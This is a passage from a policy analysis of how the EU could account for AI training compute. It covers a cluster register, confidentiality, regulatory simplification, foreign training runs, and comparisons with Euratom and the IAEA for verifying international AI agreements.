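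Developers would have reason to worry about secrecy. A rival that learned a company had put 50,000 chips on one training run could guess when that company's next model would appear. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the EU's energy database treats the figures for each site as commercially confidential. These rules address much of the commercial concern, but a central list of the largest clusters would also attract spies and saboteurs. The AI Office should keep exact locations separate from the details of training runs from the start, to reduce the damage from a leak.

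The cost to European companies is a weaker objection, because Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts already file a yearly report. Smaller European cloud companies have a stronger objection, since a fixed cost burdens them more than their American competitors. A reporting threshold of 1,000 chips would exempt many of them.

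The EU's effort to simplify its laws is a more serious obstacle. The European Commission's March draft for data centres, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), proposed dropping the data-traffic figures, partly because some companies had difficulty reporting them. It also stressed that the labels would add no burden because they would reuse existing data. A proposal for new reports on AI chips would go against this trend, and probably won't succeed unless a serious incident or a trusted industry group changes the politics.

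Advocates of fuller accounting can also use the simplification argument. The same draft recommends the energy database as a main source for Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, so that operators don't have to report the same figures twice. Letting the AI Office use the database would follow the same logic. A single form for energy, statistics and AI would be simpler than three separate forms, even with an extra question about chips.

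Foreign training limits what any European register can achieve, because most of the world's AI computing performance is outside Europe. The plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years may not change that much. It implies growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. These figures measure different things, but they give no reason to expect Europe's share to rise.

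The notifications already apply to models trained abroad, which is a reason to improve them first. Even with a register, the accounts would leave out training runs abroad for models that never reach the European market. Only another government could report those runs.

### Use by an international body

The obvious precedent is how the IAEA works with Euratom. The IAEA uses the European Commission's accounts and considers its inspections, but also makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. An international AI body would presumably want the same arrangement. The EU could currently offer it very little, because the body could not make its own measurements from a list of FLOP figures reported by developers.

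Proposals for verified AI agreements differ in how much they would need from a region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one by the researcher Haydn Belfield that combines national rules based on compute, an international agency modelled on the IAEA, and an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI Act already gives Europe compute-based rules, but the agency would also need verified figures, and the chip agreement would need a register.

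In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global system to trace chips from the factory to the user, with a worldwide registry, checks on buyers, supply-chain audits and reviews of compute logs. They acknowledge that the political will and some of the technology don't yet exist. A European cluster register could supply one region's entries in that registry, but the EU would also have to record imports, exports and resales, as Euratom does for uranium.

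The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a far stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. A European site with 400 H100s would be 25 times the size of that monitoring threshold but below the energy database's cut-off. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could reach the treaty's training limit in about 73 days without appearing in any of the EU records described here, except perhaps through its operator's name. The EU's accounts would need different thresholds to support such a treaty.

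Regional accounts would be more useful if other regions kept them too. A developer that trains a model in America and sells it in Europe could have to report the same run to both governments. If it declared 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to the EU and 2.5 × 10^26 to the US, the gap would prompt questions, as a difference between two fuel plants' books does. The American order would have made this comparison possible for runs above 10^26. The two governments would have had to agree on how to share confidential information and on what to count, since the Commission's exclusions could make the two figures differ even if the developer reported honestly.

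Other governments would have reason to want their own checks even if the EU's records were complete. Under the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission would choose frontier AI projects and help supply their computing time, while its AI Office supervised the models they produced. A rival government might well doubt that the Commission would look hard for an undeclared run by a project it had sponsored. Euratom faced a similar conflict because its treaty also tasks it with promoting nuclear industry, and outside inspection by the IAEA helped other countries trust its accounts.
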